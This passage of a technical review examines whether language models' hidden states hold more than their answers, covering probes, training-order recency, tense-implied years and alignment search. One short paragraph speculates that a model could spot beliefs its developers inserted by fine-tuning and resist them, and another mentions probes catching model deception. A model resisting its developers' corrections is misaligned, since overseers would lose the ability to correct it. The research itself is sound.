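| Firm's market value | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Firm's price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Share of county mortgages at least 90 days late | 0.71 | 0.41 |
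| Business establishments per 100,000 people in county | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The model answered well for common statistics and poorly for most obscure ones. Across counties and firms, the probe's rank correlation was on average 16 points higher than that of the model's answers, for both the 8B and the 70B model. This gap can't come from the probe correcting a uniform bias, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change their order or the rank correlation.

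More elaborate prompts did not close the gap between the model's answers and the probe's. Giving the model five worked examples, or telling it to think carefully, produced worse answers on average than having it complete an unfinished sentence. Qwen's reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did not consistently beat the base model it was built on, although it wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer compared with the base model's eight. A probe on the base model was more accurate than either model's written answers on most statistics.

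With about 50 labelled examples, the probe was more accurate than the model's stated answers on nearly all the statistics, but without any labels for the statistic in question it was usually less accurate. Buckmann and colleagues then replaced the missing labels with the model's own answers, errors included, and kept the true labels for other statistics. The resulting predictions beat the stated answers by 7.2 points on average. Although none of the statistics was a date, this is good evidence that the hidden states hold information missing from the answers, because the probe had no true labels for the statistic it was estimating.

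Other studies also find that probes are more accurate than the models' own answers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear classifiers on hidden states compare the sizes of numbers much more accurately than the models do in words, although the classifiers were trained for the task and the models were given one example. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model picks. After the middle layers, the first probe is correct more often than the model. The same design would suit birth years, with one probe for the true year and another for the year the model states. So far, researchers have trained these two kinds of probe on different models and different people.

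### Recognising questions it cannot answer

A model should sometimes decline to answer, for instance when a user asks about an event that happened after its training data end. A forum post from 2026 describes a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 per cent (the average of the scores on the two groups, so guessing gets 50 per cent). The model itself declined only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

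Those two figures are not on the same scale. The model also declined 27 per cent of the answerable questions, so if declining counts as judging a question unanswerable, its balanced accuracy was about 48.5 per cent, no better than guessing. The gap is real, but the probe may have detected differences in wording rather than a representation of what the model can answer. The answerable questions came from trivia-style collections, while many of the unanswerable ones were subjective or hypothetical.

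*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether a probe can predict that a model will recall a particular fact about a film, song, city or footballer. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe was right 82.0 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50.9 per cent. The paper counts a fact as known if most of the correct answer's tokens are among the model's 500 most probable, so a fact can count as known even if the model would almost never state it.

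Their results also show why a raw score means little without a baseline. The probe on the tiny Pythia 70M scored 82.2 per cent, slightly more than the one on Gemma, but Pythia's baseline was also 82.2 per cent, so the probe had found nothing useful in the hidden states.

### Why the comparison can favour the probe

A probe trained on labels learns about the task as well as about the model. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), a probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified queries by the capabilities they require with 94 per cent accuracy, while the model itself reached 68 per cent when given four examples. A classifier using only the words of the query reached 86 per cent, so training on labelled queries was enough to produce about two thirds of the probe's lead over the model. The rest may be better evidence of what the model represents internally, since the probe kept a clear advantage on queries with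 misleading wording.

Labels can also correct a constant error in dates. For example, a model might state every film's release year two years too early, while a probe makes small errors in both directions.

| Film | True year | Stated year | Probe's prediction | Stated year plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1994 | 1992 | 1995 | 1994 |
| B | 2001 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
| C | 2008 | 2006 | 2010 | 2008 |
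| D | 2015 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
| Average error | | 2 years | 1.25 years | 0 years |

The probe looks more accurate than the stated years because fitting it prevents a constant error like the model's. Fitting sets the probe's intercept, a constant added to every prediction, so that the average prediction on the training films equals their average true year. A researcher can correct the stated years in the same way, by measuring their average error on those films and adding two years to every answer. The stated years are then perfect, and the probe is the less accurate readout. The uncorrected error still matters to people who rely on the model, since a user who asks about film A sees 1992, but it isn't evidence that the hidden states contain more information than the answers.

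The scoring rule can favour the probe too. Suppose a model's information about a person leaves two equally likely birth years, 1920 and 1960. A probe fitted to minimise squared error will predict 1940 and always be wrong by 20 years, which gives a squared error of 400. The model has to name one year, so it is either exactly right or wrong by 40 years, and its average squared error is 800. With the same information, the probe therefore gets a higher R², while the model gets more exact matches because half its answers are correct and none of the probe's are. Similarly, Buckmann and colleagues found that the model recalled many county populations exactly, while the probe did not reproduce exact values.

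Disagreement between a probe and a model's answer can also have several causes. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined cases where truthfulness probes disagreed with models' factual assertions. It attributed most of them to different routes from input to prediction, and only a few to deception.

### Controls for a fair test

A fair test on birth years would score both readouts on the same people, including those the model gets wrong, and would add these controls:

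- Recalibrated answers. The researcher fits a line from stated years to true years on the probe's training items, which corrects a constant shift and any stretching of the timeline. Worked examples in the prompt give the model some of the same help.
- Repeated sampling. Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers turns a model's alternation between 1920 and 1960 into 1940, which makes squared errors comparable. The spread of the answers also shows how uncertain the output is.
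- Shuffled labels. A probe fitted to randomly reassigned birth years should fail on new people. If the researcher scores it on the people it was fitted to, it won't fail. With 4,096 weights, 8,000 people and no penalty, random labels would still give an R² of about 0.51.
- An untrained model. A network with the same design but random weights has learned no history, though its hidden states still differ from name to name. Whatever a probe can predict from them comes from the names and the labels.
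- A text-only baseline. A simple classifier or regression on the names themselves shows how much the probe could achieve without the model, as the word-vector experiments on death years did.

If the probe reads candidate answers, as in Gekhman and colleagues' study, it might also learn which answers look right regardless of the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how to prevent this. The task is to judge whether a stated final position is correct for an ant moving across a grid. The wrong positions are correct answers from other items, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a control given only the position scored exactly 0.5. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the study reports no concealed knowledge. A birth-year version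 could use other people's true birth years as the wrong answers, so that a probe would gain nothing from learning which years are common.

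## Whether a model can tell when in training it learned something

In most of the comparisons above, the researchers gave the probe labelled examples and the model few or none. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) gave both the same labels in *Fresh in Memory*, a study of exposure recency. They taught a small model about thousands of people in a known order, then tested how well a probe and the model's own answers could recover that order.

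### Taking event dates out of the experiment

Real names are poorly suited to studying how recently a model saw something in training. The pre-training data for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the model in the main experiments, already included many mentions of Cleopatra, at points in training the researchers could not observe. The word-vector experiments also showed that names indicate a person's era. A probe that seems to detect training order could therefore be detecting the century in which people lived.

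Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings such as "sjdhf". They wrote short questions and answers about each person, for instance asking when sjdhf was born and answering "1st century BC". They then split the people into six groups of roughly 2,700 and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, making five passes through each.

The model learns event dates this way, because some of the questions ask about births and deaths. But the six groups are otherwise similar, so someone from the first century BC is as likely to be in the last group as in the first. Neither the random string nor the person's dates give any clue to the stage, so if a probe can identify it, the probe must be using something that the order of training left in the model.

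To collect hidden states, the researchers gave the model a question that did not appear in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", without the answer. The probes were logistic regressions, which used a weighted sum of the hidden state's values to predict which of two training stages an alias came from. They fitted each probe on 80 per cent of the aliases from those stages and tested it on the rest, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

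### Training order in the hidden states

The researchers averaged the hidden states of the aliases from each stage, then projected the six averages onto a line from the first stage to the last. The averages fell in the exact order of training. This happened in four fine-tuning runs, two with random strings and two with phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse".

Drawing the line this way separates stages 1 and 6 by construction, so the test is whether the four stages between them fall in the right order. A random ordering would be correct one time in 24. Two of the four runs were also not used to choose the line. A line based only on the difference between stages 5 and 6 also put all the earlier stages in order, although lines based on the earliest pairs of neighbouring stages misplaced a few.

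The individual hidden states overlap a good deal, even though their averages line up neatly. Probe accuracy shows how much can be recovered for a single alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, for every pair of stages, using the last token in layer 13 of 16.

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 52 | 59 | 71 | 84 | 91 |
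| Stage 2 | | 53 | 65 | 80 | 90 |
| Stage 3 | | | 55 | 73 | 85 |
| Stage 4 | | | | 62 | 78 |
| Stage 5 | | | | | 62 |

Probe accuracy rises with the distance between stages and, at the same distance, is higher for more recent stages. A probe distinguishes stages 1 and 3 with 59 per cent accuracy, and stages 4 and 6 with 78 per cent. It distinguishes the first two stages barely better than chance. The hidden states therefore indicate roughly whether the model was trained on an alias early or late, but not the exact stage.

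Three checks confirm that the signal comes from the order of training. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels, when they used a model without fine-tuning, and when they mixed all six groups together from the start.

The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the probe separated the first and last stages with about 85 per cent accuracy. With the phrase aliases, a single pass through five times as many examples per person gave the same probe accuracy as five passes through the original set, so the effect doesn't require repeating examples.

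### Recency, repetition and familiarity

A position on this line could reflect when the model was first trained on an alias or when it was last trained on it. To test this, the researchers added a seventh stage that repeated one of the earlier groups. That group moved to the recent end, which rules out first exposure. Groups that originally came after the repeated one sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed.

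Training on a group for fifteen passes instead of five also moved its average further towards the recent end. The researchers expect that a large enough difference, such as thirty passes for one stage and three for the next, would put the two in the wrong order. A subject that fills a large part of the training data might therefore look more recent than it is.

Next, they trained the six-stage model on all the groups mixed together for another 30 passes. If the order along the line reflected only the latest exposure, it should have disappeared, because the model had now seen every group equally recently. The six averages moved closer together but kept their order. New probes still distinguished the first stage from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy for random strings (down from over 90) and about 60 per cent for phrases (down from about 80).

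Accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few mixed passes, though it should have kept falling if the line recorded the average time of all of a group's exposures. When each group has had five passes in its own stage and n passes in the mix, the gap between two groups' average times is 5/(5 + n) of its original size, which is half after five mixed passes and a seventh after thirty. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave the exact meaning of the line open, but suggest that the signal may persist because nothing in the training pushes the model to remove it.

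Aliases the model has not yet seen fall at the old end of the line. From the fourth stage onwards, the first group cannot be distinguished from unseen aliases on this line, though a different line separates them. A line running from unseen to seen aliases also puts the stages in the right order. Recency of exposure may therefore be a finer version of familiarity, or both may reflect the model's confidence.

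This would make the line a poor guide to a data cutoff, because the model has also never seen events after the cutoff. If news events behaved like these aliases, the line would place next month's election beside the material the model learned longest ago, instead of after everything else.

So far, each person's facts came from a single stage. In another experiment, the researchers included every person in both of two stages but asked different questions in each. In the first stage, for example, the model might learn when someone was born, and in the second, what they did for a living. A probe could tell which stage a question came from only about 60 per cent of the time. After mixed training, this signal disappeared.

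The difference matters for news because much of it is about people and places the model already knows. Suppose a senator who appears throughout the training data becomes president near the end of it. The hidden states might indicate that the senator is familiar or was recently seen without reliably indicating that the presidency is the new fact.

### Training the model to name the stage

For the verbal test, the researchers used a model fine-tuned in two stages, each covering 8,000 people identified by random aliases. They then fine-tuned it again to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B, using 6,400 people from each stage. On the remaining 3,200 aliases, it answered correctly 79.8 per cent of the time. Because the aliases are random, the model could not have worked out the answers from the strings themselves, so the extra training must have taught it to use information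 already stored in its weights.

The comparable figure for the probe is 90 per cent, measured with two stages on aliases it had not been fitted on. It comes from the earlier workshop version of the paper, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*. Out of 3,200 aliases, that is about 320 errors for the probe and about 650 for the model's answers, a difference far too large to come from the choice of test aliases. The 91 per cent in the table should not be compared with the accuracy of the model's answers, because it comes from the first and last of six stages.

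The probe separated the two stages with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 62 per cent for neighbouring stages in the six-stage run, but the two stages are three times as long. With four questions per person, five passes and 128 examples per training step, a stage of 8,000 people takes 1,250 steps, and one of the six shorter stages takes about 417. The midpoints of the two long stages are therefore as far apart as those of stages 3 and 6 in the six-stage run, which the probe separated with 85 per cent accuracy. The two-stage probe also had three times as many aliases to learn from, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

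The probe's ten-point lead can't come from its labels, because the model was fine-tuned on the same ones. But the researchers could fit probes at every layer and token and report the best, while the model had to carry the information through to its output. The second round of fine-tuning also changed the model's weights, which may have weakened the signal, as the mixed training did. With more careful fine-tuning, the model's answers might become as accurate as the probe's.

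The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model can report when it learned something. The 79.8 per cent result comes from a model trained to do so on 12,800 labelled examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list as an open question whether a model can ever use the signal without such training, and they do not claim that models use it in normal operation. It is also unclear whether a trained answer of this kind expresses a belief.

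Researchers are interested in whether a model carries a signal of when it learned something, partly because developers can insert false beliefs into a model by fine-tuning it on invented documents. A model that could tell which of its beliefs were new might identify the inserted ones and resist them. This is speculation about future models, and none of the experiments tested it.

### Confidence and loss as rival explanations

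A model may be more confident about material it has just been trained on, and a probe could be detecting that confidence instead of anything about time. The probe could also be detecting the length of the hidden states (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). At the last token of the prompt, hidden states for second-stage aliases are on average about 4.5 per cent longer than those for first-stage aliases. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because at another token the average lengths for the two stages are equal and the probe is still right about 70 per cent of the time.

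To test several such explanations at once, the researchers computed six statistics for each hidden state, including its length, mean and largest value. They divided the range of each statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of early and late aliases in every combination of bins. They fitted a new probe on this balanced sample and compared it with a probe fitted on a random sample of the same size, to account for the accuracy lost by using less data.

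Balancing made a clear difference at only two or three of the last ten tokens. The researchers repeated the test with seven measures of the model's output, including how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens, and found a clear effect at two tokens. They also had the model write 20 continuations from each token and balanced the samples on how uncertain and varied the continuations were. This cut accuracy by several percentage points at most tokens, but most of the signal remained.

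With five bins per statistic, 3,958 aliases remained in the balanced sample at the last token, but with 65 bins only 14 did, too few to fit a useful probe. The informative comparisons therefore use fairly wide bins, and early and late aliases in the same bin can still differ somewhat.

A short forum post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, proposes a more specific explanation. It describes a linear probe fitted to Llama-3.2-1B to predict the score the model had given the correct token just before reading it. R² was above 0.6 in most layers of the second half of the model, so the hidden state carries information about how well the model predicted the text it has just read. If the model predicts recently learned aliases better, a probe could separate early from late aliases from prediction accuracy alone.

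Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced their samples on statistics from earlier tokens, which had almost no effect at most positions. This counts against the explanation but may not settle it. The statistics in their plot seem to measure how confident the model was at each earlier token, not whether its prediction was right, and a model can be confidently wrong. The mixed training also casts doubt on the explanation, because 30 passes through all the groups together should have removed most of the difference in prediction accuracy, yet some of the order remained. The post's author presents the explanation only as a possibility. A direct test would balance early and late aliases on the probability the model gave to each alias token.

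### From fine-tuning to ordinary training

Krasheninnikov and colleagues published the paper at the 2026 ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the same main figures as the preprint. No other group appears to have published a replication, and all the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The larger uncertainty is whether the result extends to pre-training, where a model learns most of what it knows.

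There is indirect evidence that a model might be able to tell when in training it learned something. The lines from the four runs were nearly parallel, even though each run used different aliases. Probes from separate runs also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of up to 0.53, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score near zero. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this suggests that the direction already existed in the pre-trained model.

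It is less clear why pre-training would lead a model to track how recently it learned something. If documents on the same topic tended to come close together in training, a model could predict them better by keeping track of what it had seen recently. But developers usually prevent such clusters by shuffling training examples, a practice that *The Order Is The Message* (2026) traces to classical statistics, where random order makes it easier to prove that a method works. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this explanation less plausible because a model would gain little from tracking recency in shuffled data.

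Pre-training order leaves traces in a model's output. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) builds on the observation that models are more likely to memorise text that appears later in training. It correlates the probability a model assigns to each training example with the example's place in the training order. The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in a hundred million times.

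Such a small probability shows that the trace exists, but not that it is strong enough to date a single document. The method is meant to prove that one model derives from another, and a faint pattern over many examples is enough for that. Its statistical guarantee also requires the developer to have shuffled the data at random. If the order is random, the trace has no systematic connection with when the documents were written or when the events in them happened.

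Pre-training data is not always shuffled together from start to finish, as the two stages of OLMo 2 show. In their slides, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), of the chip company Cerebras, say that developers now commonly add later phases of training, and they discuss where in the schedule to place high-quality data. If developers place data by quality, how recently a model saw a document would partly reflect the document's quality. Bergsma and colleagues also find that the finished model retains some parts of its training better than others, and that this pattern can be predicted from the settings of the training algorithm. A trace of exposure order may therefore depend on those settings as well as on time.

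A developer could train a model on documents in chronological order, so that it learns about earlier events first. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares this with shuffled training on the same dated records, which include changing facts such as a person's employer. In a shuffled run, the model sees records from many different years close together, so it needs the year to predict the employer. The year helps much less in a chronological run, because neighbouring records come from about the same time. Chronological training might therefore make the order in which a model learned facts a better guide to when events happened, while giving the model less reason to connect facts with years.

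Researchers could test the link to pre-training on a model whose training order is public. They would fine-tune it in stages on invented names, find the line that orders those stages, and check whether the same line also orders documents from pre-training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest this use of the line but leave it to future work. To separate how recently the model was trained on an event from how recently the event happened, the test would need old events that appear late in training and recent events that appear early. A shuffled training run contains many of both.

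## The year implied by verb tense and the year the model states

Birth years, headlines and training stages provide researchers with labelled examples, but each model has at most one current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore inferred that year from the models' verb tenses and compared it with the year the models stated. They also searched one model for the computation behind each year, and tried to change both years with prompts, fine-tuning and edits to the weights.

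### Computing a year from verb tense

The researchers derive the tense-implied year from prompts such as "In 2021 there", changing the year each time. They count five verbs, "was", "were", "is", "are" and "will", which receive over 90 per cent of the probability on average in each of the 13 base models in the main test. They count present and future forms together because English often uses one for the other, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

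Here are some invented probabilities for one model.

| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 2021 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 2022 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 2023 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 2024 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The tense-implied year is 2023, the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past forms. The researcher infers this year from the change in verb probabilities, and the model never outputs "2023" as an answer.

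The change from past to future tense comes near the end of the training data because people choose a tense based on when they are writing. In a page written in 2018, "In 2022 there" would be followed by "will", and in a page written in 2023 it would usually be followed by "was" or "were". A model trained on both learns the mixture. Most text about years long before the data end was written after those years, and all text about years past the end was written before them.

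OLMo 2's training data are public, so the researchers could check this by counting which verbs followed the exact phrase "In [year] there" in a sample from each of its two pre-training stages. These counts implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. A looser count, of years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence, gave 2017 and 2023. The year implied by the models' own verb tenses also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter version (OLMo2-1B) and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion version (OLMo2-7B). Counting phrases therefore gives nearly the same year as the finished model, which suggests that the tense-implied year reflects statistics of the training text.

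Six other templates, with many more verbs, also gave a consistent change of tense, so the result does not depend on one phrase. The researchers also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2021" and "The mood is celebratory in 2021", and compared the probabilities of the whole sentences. The change from past to present remained, and both versions of the sentence became much less probable just after the data cutoff.

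### How close the tense-implied year comes to the cutoff

Across the 13 base models, the year implied by verb tense missed the data cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for a method based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The perplexity method looks for the month whose version of a set of documents the model predicts best.

Another version of the tense test included a month in the prompt. The table gives average errors in months for groups of models with similar cutoffs.

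| Base models | Data cutoff | Tense-implied year | Error, year prompt | Error, month prompt | Error, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Pythia models, GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019–2020 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| OLMo-7B, Falcon-RW-7B, RedPajama-7B | Early to mid 2023 | 2021–2022 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 1 | 62 |
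| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | 12 | 61 | 63 |

The tense and perplexity methods are about equally good for the five oldest models. Nearly all of the tense method's advantage comes from the eight newer models, for which perplexity gives dates between 2018 and 2020.

The month version has an average error of 0.75 years, and more than half of that comes from OLMo2-7B, whose verbs do not change tense until January 2029. Without that model, the average falls to under five months. The same model gives 2024 when the prompt has no month, so adding a month can greatly distort the measurement. The year version overstates this model's error because the scoring counts 2024 as a full year away from December 2023, although January 2024 is the next month.

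Each of the 13 models has a cutoff year of either 2020 or 2023. Always guessing 2023 would give an average error of 1.15 years, so an average error of 0.85 years is less impressive than the comparison with perplexity suggests. Better evidence is that the tense-implied year is 2019 or 2020 for every model with a 2020 cutoff and 2021 or later for every model with a 2023 cutoff.

### Asking for the year

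The researchers used ten prompts to measure the stated year. They gave fine-tuned models instructions such as "As of today, what is the year?" and base models text to continue, such as "Today, the year is". The stated year is the average of the years in the answers, rounded to a whole number. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so the answers vary because of the wording of the prompts, not random sampling.

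| Model | Stated year, with spread across prompts | Average probability of the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, base | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% |
| OLMo2-7B, base | 2016 ± 3.8 | 5.7% |
| OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60.0% |
| OLMo2-7B, fine-tuned | 2023 ± 0.0 | 52.5% |

A single outlier could account for the small base model's spread of 15 years. For example, nine answers of 2016 and one of 1966 would give 2011 ± 15.0. Some of the base-model prompts could easily produce such an outlier. "Write a story. Story: The year is" does not ask about the present, so a story set in 1966 would be a good continuation.

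Fine-tuning removes the disagreement, and all ten prompts then produce 2023, the year of the data cutoff. Later stages of training barely change this answer, and the tense-implied year also stays in 2023 or 2024. So for the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, both estimates fall within about a year of the cutoff, and the stated year is at least as accurate as the tense-implied year. The tense-implied year was clearly more accurate only for the base models, which have not yet been trained to answer questions.

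For a user in October 2026, both readouts are about three years behind the current year.

To find out why fine-tuning helps, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated it on OLMo2-1B with altered data. In one version they deleted every conversation containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the conversations and no four-digit years. The resulting model produced 2021 for nine of the ten prompts and no year for the other, though the average probability of the answer was only 19 per cent. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough for the model to produce a consistent and fairly recent year using what it had learned in pre-training. A control model, fine-tuned on the unaltered conversations, produced 2023.

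The last two years of accuracy thus came from dates in the fine-tuning data, where 2023 was the most frequent year. This time the fine-tuning conversations mentioned the right year many times, which helped the model's answers in the way that labels usually help a probe. The year implied by the base model's verb tenses required no such examples. Fine-tuning on older conversations would produce an older stated year.

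### How distributed alignment search works

Next, the researchers looked for the part of the hidden state that determines the verb's tense. They used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* for interchange interventions on information spread over many numbers. Copying individual numbers from one hidden state to another would miss such information, because each number may contribute to several concepts.

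The search for a single direction at a given layer and token goes as follows.

1. The researcher pairs two prompts, for instance "In 1960, there" as the base and "In 2040, there" as the source, and writes down the output that the base should give if its year were 2040, which is a present or future verb.
2. The model runs on both prompts, and the researcher saves the hidden states.
3. A rotation turns both hidden states so that one coordinate lies along a candidate direction. The researcher replaces that coordinate of the base with the source's value, then rotates the base state back.
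4. The model finishes its run on the base prompt from the altered hidden state.
5. An optimiser adjusts the rotation to make the desired output more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure repeats over thousands of pairs.

When the candidate is one direction v of length 1, the third step amounts to

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). The base state is (5, 0) and the source state is (0, 10). Their values along v are 3 and 8, so the swap adds 5v, or (3, 4), to the base state, giving (8, 4). The new state's value along v is 8, the same as the source's, and its value perpendicular to v is unchanged from the base state.

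The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the swap has the intended effect. The search therefore looks for a direction that changes the output. This direction can differ greatly from the one a probe finds, as it did in the birth-year experiments on Llama-2-7B.

### A direction that controls tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the search on OLMo2-7B with years from 1000 to 4000. They used 20,480 pairs to fit the rotation and 1,024 to test it, and kept only prompts on which the model already chose the expected tense. They repeated the search at every layer and token. From layer 4 to layer 22, at the last token of the year, a single direction was enough to control the tense of the next verb.

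A randomly chosen direction scored 14 per cent, the share of test pairs whose tense should stay the same. The researchers also ran the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights, where it scored zero. This control matters because an optimiser can sometimes find a usable direction in a network that has learned nothing, as Geiger and colleagues saw in random networks once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

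The researchers found the same location by ablation. They set the attention or feed-forward contributions of five neighbouring layers to zero, one token at a time, on 35 prompts with past years and 35 with future years. The tense shifted most when they removed early layers at the year's tokens or late layers at the final token. This is consistent with the model processing the year where it appears and passing the result to the end of the prompt. For future years, the effect was stronger at the last digit, which OLMo 2's tokeniser separates from the first three.

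The direction's exact meaning is less certain. In early layers, the swap also works when the source is a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is". Its success rate falls from 100 per cent in layer 4 to 62 per cent in layer 18 and 35 per cent in layer 22, and the researchers suggest that the direction becomes specific to dates in later layers. But the success rate for swaps into an upper-case version of the prompt, "IN 1960 THERE", also falls over these layers, from 74 to 41 to 39 per cent. By layer 22, swaps with real years in capitals succeed only slightly more often than swaps with numbers in a sum, so some of the decline is probably because the direction transfers less well to any unfamiliar prompt.

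The experiment measures only tense, so a direction that encoded only whether the year falls before or after the switch would score as well as one that encoded the year itself. Geiger and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in a model that judged whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "vehicle". Part of the hidden state seemed to represent the relation between the words, but a second search split that part almost perfectly into one piece for each word's identity, so the relation itself was not stored there. A comparable test on OLMo2-7B could separate the year in the prompt from the result of comparing it with the present, but van Adrichem and colleagues do not report one.

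On either reading, the direction represents the year in the prompt. Its value changes when the prompt changes from 1960 to 2040, whereas a stored estimate of the current year would stay the same, so the direction can't show that the model takes the current year to be 2023. The year at which the model switches tense may exist only in the weights that turn a year into a tense, spread over many separate associations between particular years and verbs.

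#### Can the search create what it finds?

Researchers disagree about how much a successful search proves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that researchers usually treat an alignment with low error as sufficient evidence that the network implements the proposed algorithm.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a swap can mislead. In a simple example, the hidden states of the two prompts differ by 10 along one direction, but no later layer uses it. They are the same along a second direction, at right angles to the first, but a change along it would alter the output. A swap along the direction halfway between the two moves the hidden state by 5 along each. The output then changes as predicted, even though the model used neither direction to carry that information on these prompts. Makelov and colleagues found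 this happening in a real model, in a feed-forward layer that contributed almost nothing to the task.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), by the researchers who developed distributed alignment search, accepts that swaps can make inactive parts of a network affect its output. It argues that this is not a problem because ordinary interchange interventions have the same effect, as do explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound.

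This dispute casts fairly little doubt on the year direction. The direction lies in the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. The ablations also give separate evidence that the same layers and tokens matter.

### No common pathway for the stated year

When a model is asked to state the year, the year is its output, so the question contains no year token to swap. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore used only ablation. They gave OLMo2-7B four kinds of prompt, which asked for either the current year or today's date, as either a question or an unfinished line such as "Current year:". Each kind had ten versions with different worked examples. They measured how much each ablation changed the model's preference for its first year token, usually the "202" of a year in the 2020s.

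The results were fairly consistent within each kind of prompt, but the important tokens and layers differed between kinds. The largest effects often came from the first token of the prompt. Language models tend to attend heavily to that token regardless of its meaning, so disrupting it can affect almost any answer.

The researchers conclude that the stated year lacks a consistent mechanism and does not depend on the pathway behind verb tense. Their evidence is weaker for the claim that it lacks a consistent mechanism. They ran the tense ablations on prompts of one form, whereas the stated-year ablations compared four, and a pathway may well look more consistent when every prompt has the same form. Running the tense ablations on the six alternative templates would make the comparison fairer. Ablation can also miss a mechanism that has a backup elsewhere in the model.

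### Changing the year with a prompt

If the year implied by verb tense and the year the model states both came from one stored year, changing that stored year should shift them together. The easiest way to try this is to give a date in the system prompt. The researchers tested all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 on two fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-1B. One had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other was fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" throughout.

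The version with practice stated the prompted year exactly in 94.6 per cent of cases, compared with 50.7 per cent for the ordinary version. The year implied by verb tense matched the prompted year in only 1.7 and 1.4 per cent of cases respectively, or about six and five of the 351 years. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the prompted years could have matched.

The largest failures involve dates that no deployed model will encounter. With 1988 in the prompt, the verbs changed tense at 2022, and with 2223 they changed at 2023. With 2029 they changed at 2029, as requested. A model with a 2023 cutoff needs to handle 2025 or 2026, and a success rate averaged over three and a half centuries is a poor measure of how well it handles those years.

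The tense-implied year also misses part of the model's behaviour, because it is only the first year for which the past forms are less probable than the others. For each year, the researchers calculated the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of the tense that would be right if the target were the present. Equal odds in every year would give an average of 0.69. With 2029 in the prompt, the model with practice averaged 0.91, although its verbs changed at exactly the right year. Each year before 2029 adds at most 0.69, because the past forms are at least as probable as the others there. The later years must therefore average more than 0.91, which means that the model often gave the past forms the higher probability for years well after 2029. An unchanged tense-implied year therefore does not show that the prompt left the verbs unaffected.

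The researchers repeated the test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, without any special fine-tuning.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense-implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
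| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

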